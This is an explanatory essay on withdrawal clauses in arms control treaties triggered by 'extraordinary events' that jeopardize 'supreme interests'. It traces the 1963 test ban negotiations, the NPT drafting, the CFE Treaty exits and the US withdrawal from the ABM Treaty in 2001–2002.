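# Treaty withdrawal clauses triggered by extraordinary events that threaten supreme national interests

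## What is a supreme-interests clause, and how does it differ from other ways out of a treaty?

A supreme-interests clause is a treaty article that lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The wording goes back to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Most large arms control treaties since then have included some version of it. The clause became well known when the United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty) in 2002, and North Korea invoked another, in 1993 and again in 2003, to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

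### The wording, piece by piece

The NPT's clause is Article X, paragraph 1. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' online text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each party may withdraw "if it decides" that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject "have jeopardized" its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of the events it has in mind. The ABM Treaty's clause, Article XV, paragraph 2, has almost the same wording, as the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) shows. The main difference is the notice, which is six months and goes only to the other party.

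Under both clauses, a party withdraws "in exercising its national sovereignty", which presents withdrawal as a right that states already have. The clauses then attach a condition, which fits a little awkwardly with an existing right. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, read the combination as a compromise between a Soviet belief that states may always leave a treaty and an American wish to write the terms down. The words "if it decides" let the departing state judge whether the condition is met. Lawyers call such a condition self-judging, though they disagree about how far that puts it beyond challenge.

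On paper, the clause sets a fairly demanding test for the state to apply. The events must be extraordinary, so it is not enough that the treaty has become expensive or irksome. They must also "have jeopardized" the state's interests, and on a strict reading the perfect tense excludes a danger that a government only expects. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, so a party to a nuclear test ban could not properly cite a trade war. "Supreme interests" presumably means something close to national survival or basic security, but neither treaty defines the phrase or gives an example of a qualifying event.

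The remaining requirements are procedural. During the notice period, a departing state remains bound by the whole treaty, and the other parties have time to protest, bargain or prepare. The withdrawing state must also give its reasons in a written statement of events. Nielsen and Simpson cite the treaty lawyer Anthony Aust for the point that a party which must give a statement must also "have grounds for its decision". But *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (Kirgis, 2001) notes that the ABM Treaty has no mechanism for testing those grounds. The NPT has none either. It requires notice to the Security Council, which can act under its own powers, but the treaty doesn't give the Council a vote on the withdrawal.

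### What the NPT and the ABM Treaty required

The NPT divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons by any route (Article II) and to accept safeguards (Article III), under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material in peaceful use does not go into weapons. Article IV confirms all parties' right to nuclear energy and commits them to share equipment and know-how. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

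A non-nuclear party may therefore build up a large civilian nuclear industry, with foreign help, as long as the inspectors can see it. The treaty's text doesn't require a state that withdraws to give any of it back. The treaty originally had a 25-year term, after which a conference would decide its future, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Since then, Article X, paragraph 1 has been the only way out that the treaty itself provides.

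The ABM Treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union, had the narrower purpose of limiting defences against long-range ballistic missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the reasoning was that building such a defence gives an adversary a motive to build more offensive weapons to overwhelm it. Article I banned a defence of the whole national territory. Article III allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country.

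Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A government that wanted such a defence would therefore be restricted by the treaty years before it had anything to deploy. Article IX barred both sides from transferring their systems to other states or stationing them abroad. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other "national technical means", and took its complaints to a joint commission.

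### Treaties with the clause, and some without

The original clause, in the 1963 test ban treaty, is the simplest. It requires three months' notice to the other parties but no explanation (The American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations to the Moscow Nuclear Test Ban Meeting*, 1963). The NPT's drafters added requirements to notify the Security Council and to provide a statement of the extraordinary events. The treaties that followed kept the statement, including the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty; Reagan Library, 1987), the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE; Federation of American Scientists), and the Chemical Weapons Convention (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal*).

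| Treaty and article | Notice period | Notice goes to | Statement of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963), IV | 3 months | All other parties | No |
| NPT (1968), X.1 | 3 months | All other parties, UN Security Council | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), XIII | 3 months | All other parties, UN Security Council | Yes |
| ABM Treaty (1972), XV.2 | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
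| INF Treaty (1987), XV.2 | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| CFE Treaty (1990), XIX.2 | 150 days | All other parties, depositary | Yes |
| START I (1991), XVII | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), XVI.2 | 90 days | All other parties, Executive Council, depositary, UN Security Council | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996, not in force), IX | 6 months | All other parties, Executive Council, depositary, UN Security Council | Yes |
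| New START (2010), XIV | 3 months | The other party | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), 17 | 12 months | Depositary | Yes |

The depositary is the government or official that keeps the original treaty and passes on notices. START I and New START were the main US–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear arms. The notice periods for START I, New START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons come from the appendix to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), which surveys the exit terms of older treaties. The appendix wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months; Article X sets it at three months.

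The column of recipients reflects a view of who has a stake in a withdrawal. David Sloss, a law professor who had worked on the North Korean case inside the US government, made this point in a reply published with Kirgis's note. Withdrawal from the NPT is treated as a concern of all its parties and the Security Council, while withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is treated as a matter between two governments.

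A few treaties add to the formula. The 2017 treaty bars a party from leaving during an armed conflict. The CFE Treaty, which capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that states could hold in Europe, specifically allows a party to leave if another party builds up weapons outside the treaty's limits enough to plainly threaten the balance of forces. This trigger depends on an external fact, which other states can examine and dispute. The CFE Treaty also requires the depositary to convene a conference within 21 days of any notice of withdrawal.

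Other treaties let a party leave without giving a reason. States had to wait until the Paris Agreement on climate change had been in force for three years, but can now leave on one year's notice. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also has a one-year notice period, and Nielsen and Simpson note that it requires no statement of events. These treaties restrain withdrawal through delay, while the supreme-interests clause relies on a condition. Because the departing state judges for itself whether that condition is met, the clause can allow a faster exit. A government willing to make the required declaration can leave the NPT in three months, a quarter of the time the Paris Agreement requires. Three months is also short by general standards. Finke reports that a four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile among the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

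### The exits in the general law of treaties

States that lack such a clause, or prefer not to use it, rely on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, operate and end. Kirgis describes it as mostly codifying customary law, the unwritten rules that apply to states whether or not they have joined the Convention. The Convention, as printed by the British government in FCDO (1980), distinguishes three things that news reports tend to confuse.

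Withdrawal is the departure of one party. In a multilateral treaty, the others remain bound to each other, even if fewer remain than the treaty needed to enter into force. Termination ends the treaty for everyone, as does withdrawal from a treaty with only two parties. Suspension leaves the treaty in existence but temporarily releases the states concerned from performing it, and they must not obstruct its resumption in the meantime. None of the three is retroactive. Under Article 70, a state that leaves no longer has to perform the treaty, but obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a party survive, so it remains responsible for earlier breaches.

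Article 54 lets a party withdraw either under the treaty's own provisions or, at any time and for any reason, with the consent of all the parties. Withdrawal under a supreme-interests clause is the first kind. This makes it compatible with *pacta sunt servanda*, the basic rule that states must keep their treaties, even though a right to leave at one's own discretion seems to contradict that rule. Ahlström argues in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the clause was part of the bargain, so a state that invokes it is acting on what everyone agreed. The state only has to show that it has met the clause's own terms.

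Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state that wants to leave must show that one of these exceptions applies and give twelve months' notice. This rule is nearly the opposite of the Soviet position in the NPT talks, and it makes a written withdrawal clause valuable to a state that may later want to leave.

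Article 60 deals with material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The complaining state must prove that another party committed such a breach. If the treaty is bilateral, the injured party may then suspend or terminate it. Terminating a multilateral treaty requires the unanimous agreement of the other parties. A single state can at most suspend it, and only if the breach specially affects that state or if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Arms control treaties are the obvious candidates for that last category. Under a supreme-interests clause, a state can instead treat another party's cheating as the extraordinary event and leave the treaty, even if the other parties don't agree that any cheating occurred.

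The clause most closely resembles Article 62 of the Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 bars a state from invoking such a change to leave a treaty unless certain conditions are met, and Kirgis counts five. The change must affect circumstances that existed when the states made the treaty, it must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. The state that invokes the article must prove all five, and it cannot rely on the article if the change results from its own breach.

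The supreme-interests clause has neither of those last two restrictions. An event that the negotiators foresaw can still be extraordinary, and the clause's wording does not bar a state that has itself been violating the treaty from invoking it.

The procedures also differ. A state that relies on Article 56, 60 or 62 of the Vienna Convention must notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. On the usual reading, these requirements don't apply to a state that uses the treaty's own withdrawal clause, because it isn't relying on a ground in the Convention. In both cases, Article 68 allows the state to revoke its notice at any time before it takes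 effect.

### The exits side by side: the CFE Treaty

The recent history of the CFE Treaty includes most of these routes. The Dutch government, as the treaty's depositary, records it in *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the treaty after 150 days, the same period the withdrawal clause sets. The United States objected that the treaty had no provision for suspension and that customary law did not justify one in the circumstances. Britain reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach.

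In June 2023 Russia gave notice again, this time of withdrawal, with effect from 7 November. The other parties bitterly condemned the move, which came during the invasion of Ukraine, but they no longer had a legal objection. In its note, Italy accepted that the withdrawal was "consistent with a general right provided in its Article XIX". Withdrawal had a firmer legal basis than the earlier suspension because the treaty had a clause for it.

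After Russia left, the other parties were still bound to one another to limit their forces, while the region's largest army was free of those limits. Most chose to suspend the treaty. Italy argued under Article 62 that nobody in 1990 had foreseen one party launching a full-scale war on another, and that no one would have signed without Russia. On that argument, one state's lawful withdrawal can be part of the fundamental change that releases the others. Germany cited extraordinary events and damage to its "supreme interests" in its note and waited the 150 days set by the withdrawal clause, but it announced a suspension. France and Italy said they had stopped short of withdrawal so that the treaty could one day resume. Belarus relied on Article 60. In October 2023 it suspended the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic alone, and Poland objected within a month. In June 2024 Belarus declared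 the whole treaty suspended under the same article.

Portugal followed the Convention's procedure most carefully. In November 2023 it announced its intention to suspend the treaty and asked the depositary to report any objection within three months. When none came, it treated its suspension as effective from 29 February 2024. If a state had objected, Portugal would have had to seek a settlement first. Russia had no such obligation when it withdrew. The treaty required a conference to discuss the withdrawal but gave the conference no power to stop it.

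## Why did the negotiators leave the trigger undefined?

The United States initially tried to define the trigger. In August 1962, it and Britain submitted a draft test ban treaty in Geneva that listed the events allowing a party to leave. According to Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), a party could withdraw if another party broke the treaty, if a state outside it set off nuclear explosions that might endanger the party's security, or if nobody could tell who was responsible for a threatening explosion. A conference would examine the departing state's reasons. In July 1963, when American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to finish the treaty, the Americans gave up the list in less than a week. The cables between Moscow and Washington show how that happened.

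### The Soviet refusal and the American offer

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, opened on 16 July by asking that the treaty have no withdrawal clause. Harriman, the head of the American delegation, reported the argument to Washington in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*. Gromyko did not deny that a government might one day want to leave, but he asked why the treaty should "relish this possibility", which he said would only make a poor impression on the public.

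Both sides already had a contingency in mind. Gromyko was thinking of France, which had nuclear weapons and might go on testing them. He said the Soviet government would have to examine the situation if that happened. Averell Harriman was concerned about China, which had not yet tested a weapon. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, agreed that it was hard to talk of divorce when entering a marriage. But as a lawyer, he thought that governments with such reservations should write them down, and that a notice period would guard against a sudden exit.

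The three men also discussed leaving out the clause and letting each government announce its own reservations. Hailsham, who preferred a defective agreement to none, could have accepted this, but Harriman could not because of the Senate. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had assured senators at a hearing earlier that year that any test ban would come before them as a treaty, which needed a two-thirds vote. Harriman expected that without a withdrawal clause, senators would write their own reservations, some of which Moscow would dislike.

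According to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman called the clause "absolutely essential" when the talks resumed that day but was flexible about its form. He suggested calling it a "duration clause" and opening it with the expectation that the treaty would last indefinitely and that all states would join. Gromyko replied that the substance was the same.

Harriman could also trade away an article in the Western draft that allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, if all three original parties consented. Gromyko disliked that article too, and Harriman said he believed the United States could drop it if the Soviets accepted a withdrawal clause. Washington had authorised the exchange the day before, on the understanding that an amendment might later permit peaceful explosions. Harriman wrote that night in *Telegram From the Embassy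 in the Soviet Union* that Gromyko's tone left "little doubt" about the outcome.

Harriman's initial requests already pointed towards general language. On 16 July he had told Gromyko that the formula should be broad enough to cover all the American reservations, above all a Chinese test, and that it should name no country.

### The trigger that Gromyko turned down

On 18 July Gromyko asked Harriman again whether he could do without the withdrawal clause, then read out a Soviet version. The State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18* reports that Gromyko recommended this version because it made no reference to "violators" and treated withdrawal as simply an exercise of every state's sovereignty. It allowed a party to leave because of "extraordinary circumstances" but did not specify what those circumstances had to concern. Harriman's first reaction was that it seemed very interesting.

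Officials in Washington liked it much less. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records a White House discussion of three competing versions. George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty that a party could withdraw from for reasons unconnected with nuclear testing. He added that the Soviet Union had justified resuming its tests in 1961 on roughly the same grounds that its clause would now allow. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought that the Soviets wanted a treaty and would accept the American wording if Washington waited.

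Harriman therefore returned on 19 July with a named trigger. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* shows him objecting that "extraordinary circumstances" might be almost anything. He wanted to replace the phrase with the condition that "any nuclear explosion has occurred in prohibited environments", meaning the atmosphere, space or under water. He also proposed a time limit, so that no party could cite an explosion from the distant past to justify leaving. A government could then have withdrawn only fairly soon after an event that other governments could detect.

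Gromyko answered that this was the old Western formula, which singled out a possible violator. Harriman said that someone outside the three governments might set off the explosion, and that he did not expect any of the three to do so. He offered to remove the word "prohibited" in case it implied an accusation, but Gromyko thought this changed little. When Hailsham asked whether the Soviets would object to any definition tied to a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation, Gromyko replied, "Yes, indeed!"

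When Hailsham asked him to sum up, Gromyko said that broader language was better because it would cover explosions anyway, and "all of us would understand that this is what is referred to". By his account, the disagreement was about the treaty's wording. Harriman nevertheless hinted that the talks might break down over it.

Gromyko's stated reason does not quite explain his refusal, since a state that had never joined the treaty could not violate it. Shaker gives a better explanation, which is that the Soviet delegates apparently wanted to avoid pointing too directly at China. The American wording named no country, but all the negotiators knew that Washington was worried about a Chinese explosion. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations, one American assessment held that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, meant to isolate China by getting as many other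 states as possible to sign. This is compatible with Shaker's explanation, since Khrushchev could want China isolated and still not want to sign a text that treated another communist state as the likely culprit.

### The power to break a treaty and the right to leave it

In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Rusk told Harriman to hold firm. He called the Soviet version "totally illusory" because a party could cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason. He then suggested easing tensions with an informal talk about the Western legal distinction between the power to abrogate a treaty and the right to withdraw under its terms.

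Rusk wrote that a state always has the power to withdraw from a treaty, since no treaty will physically hold it if its supreme national interest is in danger. It has the right to withdraw only if another party has violated the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. Writing that right into a treaty reduces neither the state's power to leave nor its sovereignty. It also protects what Rusk called the dignity of treaties. If a government leaves in circumstances that both sides would have accepted, but the treaty has no provision for it, the departure looks like a broken promise and treaties in general lose some of their standing.

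The distinction between the right to leave a treaty and the power to leave it explains why the Americans could insist on a withdrawal clause and still object to a loose one. If a government has the right to leave for any reason, the treaty promises little more than three months' warning. Gromyko did not accept the distinction. The Soviets held that a state that judged its interests to be at stake was "absolutely free" to go, and that no one could restrict that freedom. A determined government could leave on either view, but on the American view the other parties could say it had committed a breach if it left outside the agreed terms. On the Soviet view it would have done nothing wrong.

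According to Shaker, Adrian Fisher, an American lawyer on the delegation, later explained that the Soviets worried that spelling out a right of withdrawal would imply that none existed without it. The phrase "in exercising its national sovereignty" met that concern. Fisher said each government could then find its own theory in the text. Shaker also cites the legal scholar Egon Schwelb, who observed that in their own writings Soviet lawyers did not usually defend a right to withdraw without such a clause. This suggests that the Soviet theory arose partly from the needs of the negotiation.

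### What moved the two sides between 19 and 22 July

The breakthrough came from Gromyko on Saturday 20 July. Harriman had opened the session by offering to drop any mention of a "violation" if the Soviets would accept a mention of a "nuclear explosion". He repeated that the Senate would otherwise attach a reservation. Gromyko called the change "very minor", but according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*, he then offered a new version of his own. It required the extraordinary circumstances to be "related to the contents of the treaty". Hailsham thought this a substantial improvement, and Harriman said he would have to consult Washington.

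The telegram shows that the qualifying phrase was a Soviet concession, made after Soviet negotiators had been told for two days that the Senate would not accept the clause without some link to nuclear testing. Shaker, who wrote before the cables became public and relied on earlier accounts, says that the United States suggested the phrase.

The offer addressed Ball's complaint about unrelated reasons but did not restore the named trigger. On Sunday senior officials met at the State Department. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) that he had thought it "all right" to have a clause tied to the treaty's content, with 60 to 90 days' notice. The officials generally agreed that the talks were going reasonably well, then discussed how many senators would support the treaty. McCone telephoned Clinton Anderson, who supported it and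 believed that several influential colleagues did too. One of them, Henry Jackson, refused to commit himself at dinner that evening.

The Americans seem to have settled for the link because it gave the Senate an answer to the charge that the treaty meant nothing and allowed withdrawal over a Chinese test, as Harriman had wanted from the start. A definition limited to explosions would have left out some of Washington's own worries. Bundy was partly right about waiting, since the Soviets changed their position but did not accept what Washington had asked for.

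On Monday 22 July Harriman proposed to settle the rest by changing only the English translation and leaving the Russian text as it was. The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records two changes to the English: "extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events", and "contents" became "subject matter". Gromyko agreed. The first change matters a little in English, because an event has to happen, whereas a circumstance may simply exist. But the treaty makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic, and the Russian wording had not changed.

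The origin of the words "supreme interests" is less certain. The 1962 draft used "national security". Shaker mentions a suggestion that the new phrase derives from the Nassau agreement of December 1962, which let Britain use its American-supplied missiles independently when it decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. But the phrase may have had no single source, since both sides used similar language in the July talks. Gromyko spoke on 19 July of states guided by "supreme considerations of their own", and Rusk's cable referred to a "supreme national interest".

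The text did not name the countries that had caused all the difficulty. Gromyko reserved the right to make a formal statement about France. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that, in a private conversation later that day, he suggested adding to the withdrawal article a hope that all other countries would join. Gromyko doubted that this would be useful. Harriman also stated for the record that any party could seek an amendment to allow peaceful explosions, as Washington had planned.

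The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the Senate approved it on 24 September. Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was undesirable to define the extraordinary events exactly in advance. He said the flexibility was something that "we wanted and which the other side also wanted". That was a fair description of the final text, which both governments had found they could use, but it understated the disagreement during a week in which his own department had called the Soviet wording illusory and fought for a definition.

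### What the NPT's drafters added

The United States and the Soviet Union also ran the negotiations on the NPT, as co-chairmen of the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, the Geneva body that did most of the drafting. They reused the withdrawal sentence from the 1963 test ban treaty. The first American draft, of August 1965, added two duties that the 1963 clause lacked, notice to the Security Council and a statement of events. The Soviet draft of the following month copied the test ban clause unchanged. The identical drafts that the two governments tabled in August 1967 included the American additions, and the paragraph did not change again.

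The American delegate described these duties as an "additional brake on hasty withdrawal action" that did not change the basic right to withdraw. They would also allow time for consultations that might prevent a withdrawal. Shaker connects them with the conference in the 1962 draft, which would have examined a withdrawing state's reasons. The NPT brought back the statement of reasons but did not provide for a conference to examine it.

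Romania wanted to delete even the requirement to state reasons, arguing that a government alone could decide what its notice should contain. The American delegate replied that other parties would have a legitimate interest in knowing why a state was leaving. The Soviet delegate said that no one could explain the reasons better than the state itself, and that having to explain them would make a government think about how the world would judge it. Five years earlier, Gromyko had been unwilling to print even a reference to a nuclear explosion.

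Brazil objected to involving the Security Council because a withdrawing state might have to justify its decision to governments that had never joined the treaty, probably including a permanent member of the Council. The Americans answered that the Council could discuss any threat to international peace, whether or not all its members were parties to the treaty. Brazil also proposed that notice go only to the depositaries. The co-chairmen accepted neither Brazil's objection nor its proposal.

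### Proposals to narrow the grounds, and to widen them

The states without nuclear weapons had much more to lose from a bad withdrawal clause than the states that wrote the test ban did. They were giving up a weapon that a neighbour might later acquire, so they wanted a treaty that others could not easily leave but that they could leave themselves, and their proposals reflected both aims.

Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, pressed hardest for a narrow clause. Its delegate, quoted by Nielsen and Simpson, opposed giving each party "absolute discretionary power" to leave. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if another party failed to observe the treaty, or if some outside state supplied nuclear weapons to another. Both conditions concerned other countries' conduct, much like those in the 1962 draft, so a government could not have met them merely by declaring that it felt insecure.

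Burma wanted to amend the text so that parties could withdraw if the nuclear powers failed to carry out the treaty's disarmament article in good faith, a change those powers would have disliked. Sweden reached a similar result by interpreting the existing wording. Its delegate said that if a review conference found that the nuclear powers had blatantly disregarded the treaty's disarmament aims, other parties might come to regard that as an extraordinary event. Sweden could read the clause this way because the clause did not define "extraordinary events".

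Brazil proposed a looser clause that would have covered circumstances that "have arisen or may arise" and that "may affect" a country's supreme interests. Poland objected that withdrawal could then rest on arbitrary hypotheses instead of objective, verifiable facts, and the American delegate made similar comments. The drafters left out Brazil's version, which covered feared events as well as actual ones, and that choice is useful evidence of what the final wording means.

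In November 1967 Nigeria proposed letting a party leave if the treaty's aims "are being frustrated", if another state's refusal to join upset the balance of power in its region, or on the general ground of extraordinary events. Canada thought the first ground was open to too many interpretations and feared the regional one would encourage governments to delay ratification until they saw what their neighbours did. In March 1968 Nigeria replaced the list with a looser ground, "important international developments" that had jeopardized, or were likely to jeopardize, a country's national interests. It submitted this text just before the committee adjourned, and the General Assembly hardly discussed it.

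A few governments objected to any right to withdraw. Ghana's delegate found it strange that a treaty meant to create a feeling of security contained such a loophole, but Australia called withdrawal an essential last resort for a non-nuclear country facing aggression.

Neither camp won, which suited the co-chairmen. To list the grounds for withdrawal, negotiators would have had to agree on whose conduct counted as a threat, and the possible threats now included the superpowers' own failure to disarm. The co-chairmen avoided that argument by keeping the 1963 wording.

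### West Germany, Italy and the end of NATO

West Germany and Italy, the allies whose signatures mattered most to the negotiation, relied on the American nuclear guarantee that came with NATO membership. They worried that, even if no country cheated on the treaty, NATO could dissolve and leave them facing the Soviet Union without that guarantee or the right to build a deterrent of their own.

Nielsen and Simpson take the details from an account by George Bunn and two colleagues. The two governments did not want to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. They also hoped to preserve the possibility of a joint nuclear force under NATO or a future European institution. Washington and Moscow preferred a treaty of indefinite duration but conceded a 25-year first term, periodic review and the withdrawal clause, partly with these two states in mind.

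Italy proposed a second way to leave the treaty, under which it would renew every 25 years only for governments that had not given six months' notice. Canada replied that the withdrawal clause already met the need, and pointed out that states leaving under Italy's proposal would not have to explain their decision to the Security Council. The United States objected to letting a state leave without giving any reason.

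Leaving the trigger undefined reassured West Germany and Italy without an article about NATO that the Soviet Union could hardly have accepted. According to Shaker, American officials most prominently mentioned violations of the treaty as qualifying events, and Rusk publicly added the outbreak of war and the dissolution of NATO when he testified to the Senate in 1968.

Rusk said that a general war between nuclear powers would terminate or suspend the treaty without any country having to withdraw. He said a local war would not release the countries fighting it from their obligations, but one of them could invoke the withdrawal article.

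The NATO example shows how broadly the 1963 compromise could be read. The Americans had accepted "related to the subject matter" because it seemed to exclude reasons unconnected with the treaty. The end of an alliance relates to nuclear weapons only because it might remove a nuclear guarantee. If that connection is enough, many other changes in a country's military position may also qualify. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser at the time of the test ban, later doubted that a government would ever leave such a treaty solely because of matters within its subject. Shaker takes from him the argument that such a major decision would involve a far-reaching realignment of foreign policy.

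### What the vagueness bought, and at what price

The Americans justified having a withdrawal clause by pointing to the Senate, which did approve the treaty. It is less clear that the Senate needed the clause to be vague. Harriman had told Gromyko that senators would insist on a reference to nuclear explosions, but they approved a text without one. The Soviets needed general wording, and the Americans accepted it to get their agreement. The wording also let both governments avoid naming France and China in the treaty while remaining free to react to them. In the NPT, the same wording helped keep West Germany and Italy in the negotiation, and it let the superpowers avoid a list of grounds for withdrawal that might have included their own conduct.

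A named trigger would have had weaknesses too. China carried out its first nuclear test in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964, little more than a year after the test ban took effect. The test would have met the American wording of 19 July, but the United States stayed in the treaty. A single trigger would have been much harder to write for the NPT, because governments may disagree about whether a secret weapons programme exists, while an atmospheric explosion is difficult to hide. A list of triggers that was too short could also have kept cautious states from joining.

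The drafters did not write the intended trigger into the clause. Gromyko's assurance that everyone understood it to mean nuclear explosions covered only three governments and reached Washington in a secret cable, so it could not guide the many states that later signed other treaties containing the same sentence. When the United States invoked the wording in 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty, no country's nuclear test was at issue.

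The public debate on the NPT also largely passed over the danger that a state might withdraw without provocation. Nielsen and Simpson observe that the negotiators discussed withdrawal as a response to cheating by other parties or to acts by outsiders. They seem to have given little thought to unprovoked withdrawal. But some American officials warned near the end of the negotiations that a country could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), which introduces a collection of declassified documents.

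The clause would not stop a government acting in bad faith from describing some event as extraordinary and withdrawing. Shaker, who generally thought the withdrawal provisions acceptable, conceded that such a government would meet "no boundaries" except the reactions of the other parties and the Security Council's consideration of its reasons. He thought that the Council, once notified, could investigate a withdrawal aimed at acquiring nuclear weapons as a source of international friction, and could impose sanctions if it found a threat to the peace. However, any permanent member could veto sanctions.

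## How did the United States leave the ABM Treaty?

On 13 December 2001 the United States notified Russia that it was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, and the treaty ended six months later, on 13 June 2002. The Bush administration wanted defences against missiles that countries other than Russia might one day fire, and had concluded that it could not build them while the treaty was in force. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

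### What the treaty blocked

The treaty allowed some missile defence. The Soviet Union used its one permitted site to defend Moscow, while the United States built a system in North Dakota and dismantled it within a few months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002). Both countries could also build defences against aircraft and short-range missiles.

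The administration wanted much more than that. The treaty banned a nationwide defence and mobile or space-based systems, and Article VI also restricted the test programme. It banned giving non-ABM missiles, launchers and radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, or testing them in that role. The United States could not, for example, test a ship's air-defence radar as part of a defence against long-range missiles.

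George W. Bush proposed eliminating the treaty in a September 1999 campaign speech, according to the *Russian Life* magazine article "U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty". In May 2001, as president, he said the United States should leave the treaty's constraints behind because Russia was no longer an enemy and the threat now came from small numbers of missiles in the hands of irresponsible states.

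Kirgis thought the May speech laid the groundwork for claiming a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify withdrawal under the general law of treaties. By August, John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, had indicated that the United States might use the treaty's own withdrawal clause instead. This was easier because it avoided the general law's strict conditions.

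### The failed talks with Russia

The Bush administration would have preferred to leave the treaty jointly with Russia, because a joint withdrawal would not have required extraordinary events. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld admitted to spending most of the year looking for a basis on which "we could withdraw together". President Vladimir Putin told the *Financial Times* that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only ways to leave it jointly.

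Russian Life describes the final talks. In Shanghai on 21 October, Putin offered to let the United States test missiles for a set period, with Russian observers and a degree of Russian approval. The Americans found this unacceptable. Rumsfeld then went to Moscow, where Putin repeated that he would not allow unrestricted testing, and Rumsfeld replied that this left the United States no choice but to withdraw. During the same visit, Rumsfeld and Putin's security adviser discussed whether to announce the withdrawal before or after Putin's upcoming trip to the United States.

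On 12 November Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told Russian officials in New York that the United States would leave the treaty unless Russia allowed it complete latitude. When Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, asked how likely she thought Russia was to accept such a deal, Rice said she thought it was a good one for Russia.

By this stage the two sides were arguing about how much control Russia would keep over American tests. The Shanghai offer suggests that some of the tests could have gone ahead under the treaty, at least for a time, but only with Russia's continuing consent.

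### The note, read against the clause

The State Department sent the same note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The clause required notice only to "the other Party", which had been the Soviet Union. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had signed agreements in the 1990s accepting the treaty's obligations, but the United States had never ratified them. Notifying all four governments avoided an argument about who the other party was.

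The text has five short paragraphs and appears in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001). The administration began by noting that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991 and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. In its statement of events, it said that since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to. It said it had "recently been demonstrated" that some of them were prepared to use these weapons against the United States. It added that a number of states were developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones, to deliver the weapons.

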